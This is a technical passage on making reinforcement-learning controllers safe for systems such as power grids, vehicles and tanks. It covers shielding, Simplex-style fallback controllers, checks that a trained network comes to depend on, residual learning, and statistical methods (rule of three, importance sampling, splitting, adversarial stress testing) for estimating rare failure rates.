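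A shield is a mask that software calculates from a formal model of the system and a safety requirement. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that works out the risk of every action in every state before training starts, and blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold. In a test where agents had to avoid slipping into lava, agents shielded with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 had few violations and earned high rewards early. An agent without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

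A low threshold for each decision can still allow a high total risk. If each decision had an independent 0.001 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 decisions would be about 63%.

Shields are practical mainly for small systems or simplified models. Calculating the risk of every action requires a finite list of states, and Oh and colleagues note that a similar exact calculation for continuous systems does not scale beyond six state variables, far fewer than a power grid has. A shield also needs a model of the system, which may not be available. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the model from data the agent collects, but the agent must then explore partly unknown actions to improve the shield meant to protect it.

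### Letting a trusted controller take over

The Simplex arrangement has three parts: a capable but unproven controller, a trusted fallback, and code that decides which one is in charge. It doesn't require a list of safe actions for every state. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The fallback can be very simple. In one example from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its fallback.

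A rule-based expert is a natural fallback, and de Jong and colleagues tested this on their 14-substation grid. Their simplest check simulates the network's proposed action. If the predicted maximum load is above both 100% and the current maximum, the controller does nothing instead. In the fallback versions, an expert takes over completely once a line's load reaches 100%. Since the network acts only above 97%, these versions use it only when the maximum load is between 97% and 100%.

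The table shows results with random line outages, which lasted four hours and occurred twice a day. Decision times come from separate scenarios.

| Controller | Days completed | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 86.3% | 0.6 ms |
| Network with simulation check | 89.6% | 11 ms |
| Network with check and greedy expert as fallback | 93.8% | 33 ms |
| Network with check and N-1 expert as fallback | 95.2% | 93 ms |
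| Greedy expert alone | 81.8% | 677 ms |
| N-1 expert alone | 92.4% | 4,700 ms |

The best combination failed on 4.8% of days, compared with 13.7% for the network alone and 7.6% for the N-1 expert. It was about 50 times faster than that expert on average. The network's bias towards common actions may explain how it could improve on the expert it imitated, but the researchers did not test this. On the intact grid, the N-1 expert completed every day and the combination completed 99.97%.

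The average decision time hides some slow decisions. If a checked proposal takes 11 milliseconds and the expert takes 4.7 seconds, an average of 93 milliseconds means the expert made about 2% of the decisions. A 4.7-second wait is acceptable for a grid with five-minute steps but not for a vehicle.

The N-1 safeguard also had a gap, because the N-1 expert could not work during an outage. The greedy expert replaced it until the line returned, whether the N-1 expert was running alone or serving as the fallback. The N-1 check could therefore prepare the grid for a first failure, but not for a second one during the outage. The tests used a network trained only by imitation, so they do not show how well the arrangement would contain a controller fine-tuned with PPO.

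### Taking over while there is still time

A fallback can act correctly and still fail because it took over too late. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, and its trusted controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. With speed $v$ and deceleration $b$, the braking distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}$$

If the brakes take half a second to engage after the takeover begins, the car travels another 10 metres first. The takeover must therefore start at least 50 metres from the obstacle. If the check waits until 40 metres, only 30 metres remain for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at

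$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 30} = 10 \text{ metres per second}$$

At 40 metres, the car has not broken any limit, but it can no longer stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit, and recoverable if the fallback can also keep the system safe from then on. The check has to keep the system in recoverable states. A common method is to switch to the fallback slightly before the system would leave them, with a margin for the furthest it can move in one time step.

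The margin depends on how reversible the controller's actions are. Phan and colleagues also studied a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes but can't remove it after an overdose. The fallback can do no more than stop the pump, so before each dose the check has to predict whether blood sugar would stay above the danger level if the pump were then stopped.

Engineers also need a rule for handing control back to the network. Phan and colleagues' rover did this only when it was far enough from every obstacle to avoid another takeover for several steps. Without such a margin, control can switch back and forth at the boundary.

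Many rule-based experts have worked for years without anyone proving them safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. Such a system accepts a new command only if it has verified a complete sequence of actions that keeps it safe, and otherwise follows the last sequence that passed. The engineer can then use an unproven expert to propose the sequences, but the model used in the check must still be correct.

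### When the model is wrong

The check can work as designed and still fail to prevent a crash if its braking figure is wrong. On a wet road, the car in the example might brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared. A takeover at 50 metres would then leave 40 metres for braking, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured this problem on a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They calculated in advance the positions from which two simple path-following controllers could bring the robot back. During operation, the check predicted the robot's position a certain number of 50-millisecond steps ahead and switched to one of these controllers if the predicted position was outside the recoverable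 region. To test the check, they made the main controller steer in the wrong direction.

| Test | Look-ahead | Largest deviation from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation that matches the model | 1 step | 0.98 m |
| Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, one fallback | 1 step | 3.28 m |
| Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, one fallback | 10 steps | 0.81 m |
| Real robot, all versions | 1 step | 11.44 m |
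| Real robot, all versions | 10 steps | 1.11 m |
| Real robot, all versions | 15 steps | 0.68 m |

A one-step look-ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs of the simulation that matched the model, but not on the real robot. In the more realistic simulation, ten steps seemed to be enough, but even ten proved slightly too few on the robot. A proof about the model therefore has to be followed by tests on the real equipment. The longer look-ahead also made the fallback take over earlier than the ideal model required, so the network did less of the driving.

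Jäger and colleagues then used a 12-step look-ahead to guard a behaviour-cloned network on an urban course. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path, with about one takeover per run. However, they had not tested 12 steps with steering faults, and the network seldom needed help.

A network can also learn to predict danger when no good model exists, but the safeguard then fails when the network misses a danger. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested a learned safety filter on a robot that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. When the filter guarded a deliberately poor imitator, the robot still failed 26.4% of the time, although in most of those failures it spilled only one sweet.

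### When the network relies on the check

A check can prevent PPO from learning that an action is dangerous. Suppose the tank's network proposes closing the valve at low pressure, and the check opens it instead. The training data then pairs the proposal to close with the good result of opening. Proposing to open would have led to the same result, so training doesn't favor the safe proposal.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers to measure how safety checks affect training and performance. In a simulated spacecraft docking task, they used PPO to train controllers with a check that enforced speed limits, then tested them with and without it. In some versions, the controller also lost a little reward each time the check intervened.

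| Docking task | Penalty for interventions | Success with the check | Success without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, the controllers came to depend on the check, and the penalty reduced this dependence but lowered success with the check on. In three dimensions, the penalty improved both results. Dependence varied between training runs with the same settings, so an engineer has to test each finished controller.

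Phan and colleagues found a more extreme effect in 2019, using a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright. When the training algorithm received the fallback's action in place of the network's dangerous one, the trained network proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 tests. When the algorithm instead received the dangerous action with a large penalty, the trained network never proposed an unrecoverable action. This held for both algorithms they tested, neither of which was PPO.

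A controller's dependence on a safety check matters less if the check stays on permanently. Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 that training and operating with an ideal filter need not reduce final performance. An ideal filter blocks an action only if it could lead to a state from which failure may be unavoidable. PPO can treat the filter as part of the system it controls. Every safe policy remains available, because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged, and every other policy becomes safe. The best policy with the filter performs as well as the best safe policy without it. A filter that also blocks safe actions can reduce performance, and one that misses dangerous actions no longer guarantees safety.

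In tests with a simulated car, one filter predicted whether the car could still reach a safe stop. Controllers trained with it had no violations during training and earned at least as much reward as those trained without it. Training with a filter that used a learned estimate of danger led to some violations, though fewer than training without a filter.

More recent work also supports training the controller with the filter it will use in operation. In *FAITH* (2026), return fell when PPO did not train through the filter, because it could not adapt to the filter's corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses one filter in both training and operation so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

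How often the check intervenes shows how much the network contributes. In one version of a pendulum controller in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the check intervened on 80.6% of steps, so the fallback was in control most of the time. A safe result from such a system is weak evidence that the network itself is safe. Engineers can penalise interventions during training, keep the check on in operation, and test the network without it in a simulator. The simulator test shows how much protection would remain if the check failed.

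### Leaving the expert in the decision

The expert can also take part in every decision. In residual reinforcement learning, a network learns a small correction to the expert's action:

$$a = a_E + c\,a_{\text{res}}$$

Here $a_E$ is the expert's action, $a_{\text{res}}$ is the network's output between −1 and 1, and $c$ is the largest correction allowed. If the expert opens an adjustable valve to 0.8 and $c$ is 0.1, the final setting is between 0.7 and 0.9. PPO can't erase the expert's response, because the expert still calculates it every time. But if safe cooling requires at least 0.75, a small correction can lower the setting too far, so the final action needs a check. The method doesn't suit the tank's original valve, which can only be open or closed.

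*What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a new critic can mislead the correction network, much as it can mislead PPO after a handover. The researchers trained corrections to frozen imitators on simulated robot tasks. On the hardest task, training failed completely unless the critic's data included runs of the imitator without corrections. A separate phase of critic training did not help, mainly because SAC, the algorithm they used, adds an entropy term to the critic's targets. Standard PPO does not, so this result is not a reason to skip the critic warm-up with PPO.

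*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compares corrections with several ways of consulting an expert during training. All the methods used SAC for a million steps, and the experts were simple feedback controllers or a fixed walking pattern. The table gives final returns (higher is better).

| Method | Aircraft | Water tanks | Glass furnace | Running robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
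| No expert | −6,099 | 243.1 | 5,406 | 666.9 |
| Correction to the expert's action | 3,211 | 250.4 | 5,424 | 738.8 |
| Critic picks the expert's or network's action | 9,536 | 239.4 | 5,413 | 813.5 |
| Random choice, weighted by the critic | 9,409 | 242.7 | 5,416 | 751.2 |
| Expert controls the start of each episode | 9,291 | 239.0 | 5,405 | 817.5 |
| Expert controls the start of training | 9,651 | 237.2 | 5,409 | 773.5 |

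The correction method worked best on the water tanks and the furnace, where the expert was already good. The aircraft's expert was poor, and a small correction could not fix its errors. But when the researchers added disturbances after training, only the correction method kept a positive return on the aircraft task.

Letting the expert control the start of training gave the best aircraft result, but it depended heavily on the expert's quality. With a badly tuned expert, the return fell to −6,590, slightly worse than using no expert. With the same expert, the return for the weighted random choice fell to −4,745. When the critic picked the higher-rated action, it got no new data about the network's own actions in states where it kept choosing the expert's. This probably explains why that method did slightly worse than no expert on the water tanks.

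Berthelot and colleagues recommend using the expert alone for the water tanks and the furnace, because they say no method beat it there. Their figures do not support this for the furnace. The expert there achieved 80% of the return that reinforcement learning achieved without an expert, and every method in the table roughly matched or exceeded that return. Consulting a good expert added at most 3% on these two tasks. None of the comparisons measured individual safeguards. A method that uses the expert only during training relies on the network for every safeguard.

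Some experts keep an internal state, such as a running total of past errors. On the aircraft task, the weighted random choice lost about 70% of its return when the network did not receive this state. A network that corrects such an expert should have the state as an input, and so should a network trained by ordinary cloning.

If the expert is an optimiser, it can still make the final decision, while the network only suggests where to start the search, as in the reactor study. The optimiser still enforces its limits, so a bad suggestion mainly wastes time. But it can also lead to a poor solution or make the search miss its deadline, so the controller needs a tested fallback for when the optimiser finds no acceptable answer in time.

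## Estimating how often rare failures happen

By the earlier estimate, a controller that ignores low coolant pressure overheats the tank about once in ten million minutes. If an engineer tests it for a million minutes, or nearly two years of simulated operation, there is a 90% chance that the tank never overheats. A controller that kept the safeguard would probably produce the same clean record, so the engineer can't tell the two apart by ordinary evaluation.

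### What a clean test proves

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

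If a controller completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation with no recorded complications is safe. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug developers also use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

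After 720 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 0.4%, or one run in 240. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs, or about 5,700 simulated years if each run is a week of grid operation. If one run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about $4.7/n$, where $n$ is the number of runs, so the engineer would need about 470,000 runs in total. Even a controller with a failure rate ten times lower than required has a 26% chance of failing at least once in the first 300,000 runs.

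*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives a general-purpose bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, that would require about 18 billion runs without a failure to support the same claim. The rule of three requires far fewer because it uses the exact probability of seeing no failures.

The rule is easy to misapply when test runs are not independent. In their grid comparison, Lehna and colleagues ran each controller 720 times, using 30 random seeds for each of 24 test weeks. If every run had succeeded, the 0.4% bound would have applied to those 24 weeks with new random events. If failures depend mainly on the week's weather and demand, the test contains only 24 independent samples, and the bound for other weeks would be about 12%.

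Choosing among versions also weakens the bound. A controller that fails in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing 300 runs without failure. If an engineer tests ten such controllers and keeps whichever passes, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The chosen version needs a new test, and so does any version that PPO has changed since its last test.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions tested. If a line outage occurs in one run out of 10,000, 720 ordinary runs have a 93% chance of including no outage, so a controller that fails in every outage could easily pass.

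### Forcing the rare condition

An engineer who forces the outage can measure the controller's response directly. After 300 runs with an outage and no failures, the failure rate during outages is at most about 1%. Since outages occur in one run out of 10,000, they contribute at most about one failure per million runs. It would take three million ordinary runs without a failure to establish the same bound.

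Importance sampling extends this idea to tests that mix forced and ordinary conditions. The engineer makes some conditions more common than they are in operation and then gives each failure a weight that corrects for this. If $p(x)$ is the probability of run $x$ in operation and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate from $N$ runs is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, F_i$$

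where $F_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the engineer forces the outage in half of 2,000 runs. A failure during an outage has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 30 outage runs fail and no others do, the estimate is 30 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or 3 failures per million runs. An ordinary test would need about ten million runs to produce 30 failures.

| Result | Weight of each failure | Contribution to the estimated rate |
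|---|---|---|
| 30 of 1,000 outage runs fail | 0.0002 | 3 in a million |
| 0 of 1,000 other runs fail | about 2 | 0 |
| 1 of 1,000 other runs fails instead | about 2 | 1,000 in a million |

One failure in a run without an outage would raise the estimated failure rate from 3 in a million to about 1 in 1,000. Runs without an outage make up almost all of normal operation but only half of the test, so each one counts double in the estimate, while each outage run counts very little.

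The estimate is still correct on average, but it can be wrong in almost every individual test. Suppose the controller also fails in one out of every 100,000 runs without an outage, which brings the true rate to 13 in a million. In 99% of tests, the engineer sees none of these failures and reports about 3 in a million. In the other 1%, the engineer usually reports about 1,000 in a million.

The figure of 3 in a million is therefore an estimate only of failures caused by outages. The 1,000 runs without an outage had no failures, but by the rule of three, this only shows that the failure rate in those conditions is below 0.3%. Lowering that bound to 3 in a million would take a million runs without a failure. The engineer can instead look for other conditions that might cause failures, such as faulty sensors or sudden changes in demand, and force those too. Reporting a separate rate for each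 condition, and the bound for everything else, shows how much uncertainty remains.

Corso and colleagues formally require that the test be able to produce every run that could fail. In practice, it must also produce each important kind of failure often enough to observe it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies language models, calls neglecting some failures "under-coverage" and warns that it can make the estimate collapse even as the test finds more failures.

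Dividing each condition's weight by the total number of runs shows how much one failure in that condition would add to the estimated failure rate. In the outage example, one failure in a run without an outage would add 0.001, which is more than 300 times the reported rate. This check is more useful than looking for very large weights, a common warning sign, because the largest weight in the example is only 2.

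### Splitting a failure into stages

Multilevel splitting suits failures that develop gradually. Instead of changing how often a condition occurs, the engineer divides the path to failure into stages and estimates the chance of completing each one. The full procedure for the tank might be:

1. Start 500 runs and save the complete simulator state whenever one first reaches 82 °C. Suppose 25 do.
2. Start 500 new runs from those 25 saved states, with new random events. Save the state of each run that reaches 85 °C. Suppose 25 do again.
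3. Repeat from the new saved states, and suppose 20 of 500 runs reach 88 °C.
4. Repeat once more, and suppose 15 of 500 runs cross 90 °C.

The estimated failure rate is the product of the four fractions:

$$0.05 \times 0.05 \times 0.04 \times 0.03 = 0.000003$$

This again gives an estimate of 3 in a million from 2,000 runs, and the event counted in each stage had a probability of at least 3%. An ordinary test of 2,000 runs would show no failures 99.4% of the time. The estimate is still rough. Its standard error would be about 43% if the runs within each stage were independent, and the real error may be larger because many later runs start from the same few saved states.

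*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) uses this version, with fixed levels and stored checkpoints, to study network failures. The version in the survey by Corso and colleagues chooses the levels during the test by keeping the fixed share of runs that came closest to failure. It then creates new runs by making small random changes to the disturbances in the runs it kept. This version can be used with simulators that can't restart from the middle of a run.

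Both versions need a number that shows how close a run is to failing. Temperature works for gradual overheating, but it doesn't show that a pump is about to fail. If low pressure occurs in one minute out of 10,000, the first 500 short runs may contain none, and the procedure cannot select runs that are heading towards it. The estimate would then cover only overheating at normal pressure. An engineer can combine the methods by forcing low pressure first, using splitting to estimate how often overheating follows, and multiplying that by how often low pressure occurs.

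### Searching for failures without estimating their rate

Both methods work better if the engineer already knows what can go wrong. A search for failures can reveal conditions worth forcing, though it does not measure how common they are. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure rate. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) covers searching and estimating, as well as formal methods and runtime monitoring.

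Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning to train a second controller, the adversary, to choose disturbances, such as sensor errors, that make the controller under test fail. At each step, the adversary receives a reward of $\log p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the probability of the disturbance it chose. The run ends if the controller under test fails, and the adversary receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.

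Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total reward measures how likely the sequence of disturbances is. Suppose the tank overheats after three independent disturbances with probability 0.1 each, and also after one disturbance with probability 0.0001. The first sequence has a total reward of −6.9 and the second has −9.2, so the adversary should learn to produce the first. Its probability of 0.001 is a lower bound on the failure rate, because other sequences can only add to it. With continuous sensor noise, a single sequence gives no such bound, because any exact sequence of values has probability zero.

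Researchers first used AST on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, according to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which applies it to ships' control systems. Most tests on road vehicles have used simple academic driving programs, which fail fairly easily. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In its scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while sensor noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

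They compared AST with random noise and with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). DiFS trains a generative model on the noise sequences that brought the vehicles closest together, samples new sequences from it, and repeats the process. AST and DiFS each trained for 1,000 runs before the evaluation below.

| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
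| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The 2,000 collision-free runs put an upper bound of 0.15% on the collision rate under this noise, yet both search methods found collisions. Both methods chose the noise to cause collisions, so neither 94.6% nor 3.1% estimates how often the truck would crash.

AST found far more collisions than DiFS, but they followed a similar pattern and required noise that was much less likely. An engineer who stopped after the AST results might fix that one weakness and miss the more likely failures. Warner and colleagues also checked whether the truck could have avoided the nine DiFS collisions. Avoiding four of them would have required harder braking than the truck was capable of, and they classed the other five as planner failures.

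A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because the search may have failed. In Warner and colleagues' preliminary tests, AST caused collisions in 96% of runs at one learning rate and in 3% when the rate was about three times higher. Reducing the penalty for safe runs from 10,000 to 500 lowered the collision rate to 45% but made the noise the adversary chose more likely, probably because the adversary had less incentive to use extreme disturbances. Before trusting a search that finds no failures, an engineer can run the same search on a controller with a known fault to see whether it finds the fault.

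In adversarial scenario search, an adversary controls other parts of the scene, such as another car. The adversary can cause crashes that no controller could prevent, for example by swerving into the car under test at the last moment. *Dynasto* (2026) trains an adversarial car on a simulated two-lane highway and counts only valid failures. It uses safe following distances to help separate them from crashes caused by unrealistic driving.

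Other searches choose the starting conditions of each run. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) is designed for controllers that almost never fail. It favours difficult tasks, stays away from conditions the controller has already passed, and uses the locations of known failures to guide further tests. This relies on failures clustering. Failures from a lost safeguard often do, since a controller that closes the valve at one low pressure will probably do so at similar pressures. But the search has to find the cluster first, and difficulty may be a poor guide if low pressure looks easy at normal temperatures.

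### Predicting failures from earlier versions

A controller usually fails more often early in training, and those failures can suggest where the finished version is still weak. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used these early failures to train a network that predicts the probability of failure from a run's starting conditions. They tested it on a simulated racing car that must not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that must not fall.

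To find a failure, their method draws many starting conditions at random, runs the controller from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the controller fails. To estimate the failure rate, it uses the predictions for importance sampling. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of failure from starting condition $x$. The part of the estimate's variance that depends on the choice of test is proportional to

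$$\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}$$

This is smallest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. If one condition has a predicted risk of 4% and an equally common one has 0.01%, the test should sample the riskier condition 20 times as often, although its predicted risk is 400 times higher. The square root puts more tests in conditions that seem safe than sampling in proportion to $p(x)f(x)$ would, because an unexpected failure there would have a large weight.

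The table shows the number of runs each method needed. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five controllers. An estimate counts as reliable if it falls within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, racing car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the rate reliably, racing car | 11,000 | 750 |
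| Estimate the rate reliably, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

In these cases, finding a failure took up to 3,100 times less testing, but estimating the failure rate took only 15 to 34 times less. An estimate has to cover every important kind of failure, whereas a search can stop at the first one it finds. Training the humanoid had taken fewer than 300,000 runs, so reliably estimating its failure rate by random testing would have taken longer than the training.

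Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the safest of 50 saved versions of the humanoid controller. With random testing, 36 never failed, so they could not be ranked against each other. By testing with the predictor, they found a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

The method assumes that the final controller fails in ways related to the failures of earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it does not work when the final version's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. Forgetting during fine-tuning can cause this, because the final controller can fail in a condition that the imitator and the early PPO versions handled correctly.

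Suppose the predictor learns from early versions of the tank controller that still opened the valve at low pressure. It estimates a failure risk of 1% for ordinary starting conditions and one in a million for low-pressure ones. The square roots of these risks are 0.1 and 0.001, so the test uses low-pressure starts 100 times less often, relative to ordinary ones, than they occur in operation. If they make up one start in 10,000 in operation, they make up about one in a million in the test. A test of 15,000 runs then has a 1.5% chance of including a low-pressure start, which could reveal the lost safeguard, compared with 78% for random testing.

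Uesato and colleagues suggest two protections against poor predictions, but neither solves this problem. One is to run random testing alongside the method, which at most doubles the amount of testing. However, a few low-pressure runs are unlikely to show a failure if dropping the safeguard rarely leads to one. The other is to use a predictor that predicts higher risk for unfamiliar conditions, but low pressure may be familiar from training and recorded as safe. A simple remedy is to reserve a fixed share of the tests for each condition in which a safeguard applies, whatever its predicted risk, and to include this share when calculating the weights.

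*DreamTest* (2026) deals with part of the problem. Failures recorded during training can be out of date, so it reruns the recorded conditions with the final controller and counts only new failures. Rerunning recorded successes could also reveal safeguards that the controller has since lost, if the records include the relevant conditions.

*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) corrects the predictor during the test, retraining it when there are many new results and adjusting the weights of its predictions when there are few. The method still depends on a reasonable initial predictor, and new results can correct the predictor only for the kinds of cases the test covers.

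### Accelerated vehicle tests

Self-driving cars must crash rarely even when any of dozens of surrounding vehicles might do something unexpected. Human drivers in the United States crash about 1.9 times per million miles, according to *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). The paper combines adversarial search with importance sampling to measure rates this low. In its simulation, the surrounding cars drive normally most of the time, and a trained network controls when one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Importance weights then correct the estimated crash rate for how much more often these manoeuvres happen in the test than in ordinary traffic.

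Training the adversary was also a rare-event problem, because most moments in traffic carry no information about crashes. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers used PPO to train an adversary simply to cause as many crashes as possible. It made no progress when trained on all the data, but it learned to cause crashes when they kept only the critical moments, discarding 99.3% of the steps.

They then trained an adversary to produce an accurate estimate with as few runs as possible, and tested a driving program on 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway. Crashes occurred in 0.32% of runs with the adversary, compared with 0.000016% in normal simulated traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the test. Measuring the crash rate to within about 30% took an average of 190 million runs without the adversary and 91,000 with it, about 2,100 times fewer. At a simulated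 roundabout, the adversary reduced the number of runs needed from 8.9 million to 3,760.

An adversary can cause more crashes without making the estimate more accurate. In the same study, when the researchers trained the adversary on data from its own current strategy, it caused more and more crashes, but the weighted estimate was too low. Training it on data from a fixed strategy corrected this.

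Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two tracks, using simulated traffic that reacted to the car's movements. This exposes the car's steering and brakes to dangerous traffic without risking a collision with another vehicle.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a mixture of normal and dangerous behaviour for one selected vehicle at a time, which limits the weights. If the vehicle's behaviour is drawn from normal driving at least half the time, no single decision can have a weight above 2. The weights of successive decisions multiply, though, so ten decisions could produce a weight of up to 1,024. Changing one vehicle's behaviour at only a few critical moments limits this growth.

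The weights correct for the adversary but not for errors in the model of normal traffic. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as simulated ones, the estimate will be wrong no matter how many runs the engineer adds. *TeraSim* (2025), a simulator that builds on Feng and colleagues' method, therefore adjusts the frequency of dangerous events to match real accident rates.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes one way to make this adjustment, which is to change how often simulated drivers make particular errors until each type of crash is about as common as in real statistics. The calculation assumes that crashes increase in proportion to the errors that cause them. This holds only for small changes, so the method adjusts the error rates in repeated small steps. Matching crash statistics for human drivers doesn't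 guarantee that the simulated traffic reacts realistically to a self-driving car.

The power-grid estimate depends on its inputs in the same way. If outages occur in one run out of 1,000, instead of one in 10,000, the estimated contribution rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 100,000. An engineer without reliable outage records can use a deliberately high frequency and report the result as an upper estimate. Warner and colleagues similarly simulated the largest errors that the safety specification would allow in the truck's sensors.

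## Building the test programme

Testers should run every test on the expert, the imitator and the fine-tuned controller, because comparing the results shows at which stage a protection disappeared. If even the expert fails, the protection may never have existed, or the test may be impossible to pass. The quickest tests come first, so they can rule out a bad controller before anyone works for weeks on the slower ones.

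| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choices in states where a safeguard acts | Whether the network still makes the protective choice | Whether that choice prevents the failure |
| 2. Closed-loop runs from those states | Whether the controller gets through the condition | How it copes with conditions that nobody listed |
| 3. Sweep through a list of faults | Which faults on the list cause a failure | Failures that also need an untested load or time of day |
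| 4. Changed conditions | How quickly performance falls outside the training range | Whether the engineer thought of the right changes |
| 5. All of the above with runtime checks on and off | How much protection comes from the network and how much from the checks | Faults that mislead both, unless the tests include them |

### Tests for each safeguard

The saved states kept out of PPO's training can serve as tests for each safeguard. The tests should also include states that don't quite trigger the safeguard, because a network that always holds the tank's valve open would pass a test made up only of low-pressure states.

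Suppose the expert opens the valve in all 300 low-pressure test states, the imitator in 297 and the fine-tuned controller in 186. The imitator had learned the safeguard, and PPO then damaged it. If the imitator had opened the valve in only 12 states, the engineer would look for the fault in the recordings or the inputs instead. Logging the probability of the protective action also helps, because a fall from 0.99 to 0.70 shows that the safeguard is weakening even though the protective action is still the most probable one.

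Agreement with the expert is the wrong measure when several actions protect the grid equally well. For the N-1 check, the engineer can simulate the neural network's action together with each line failure and count how often every remaining line stays below 100%. This would have shown how much of the N-1 safeguard survived in the Huawei team's Senior. The expert needs the same test for comparison, because in some states no action passes.

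### Closed-loop runs from the same states

In the next test, each controller continues from those states, as in the NetHack experiment. All three should face the same random events, and the runs must last long enough for delayed failures to appear. For example, an overloaded line on the contest grid disconnects only after three steps.

Besides testing from states recorded from the expert, the engineer should let each controller run normally and trigger the fault at a random moment, because fine-tuning may lead the controller into states the expert never reached. For example, if PPO has taught the tank's controller to save energy by running at 84 °C instead of 78 °C, it will have less time to react to a drop in pressure than the expert ever had.

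### Sweeping through faults

Some faults can be listed completely. A grid with 186 lines has 186 possible single outages and

$$\frac{186 \times 185}{2} = 17{,}205$$

possible pairs. If the controller can act between the two outages, their order matters and the number of pairs doubles. Testing three controllers on every unordered pair from 20 starting situations takes about a million runs. At ten seconds each, that is 120 days on one processor, or a little over a day on 100. The single outages need only 11,160 runs, so they should come first.

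When a full sweep would take too much computation, a fast approximate calculation can pick out the worst pairs for detailed runs. The benchmark *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) sets a similar problem for AI agents, which may check only 80 of the 1,035 possible two-branch outages on a smaller grid. Its approximate calculation leaves out voltage limits, so it could miss outages that mainly affect voltage. A controller can also fail after an outage that looks mild, so a random sample of the remaining pairs is worth testing too. If 300 sampled pairs produce no failures, up to 1% of the remaining pairs, or about 170, could still cause one.

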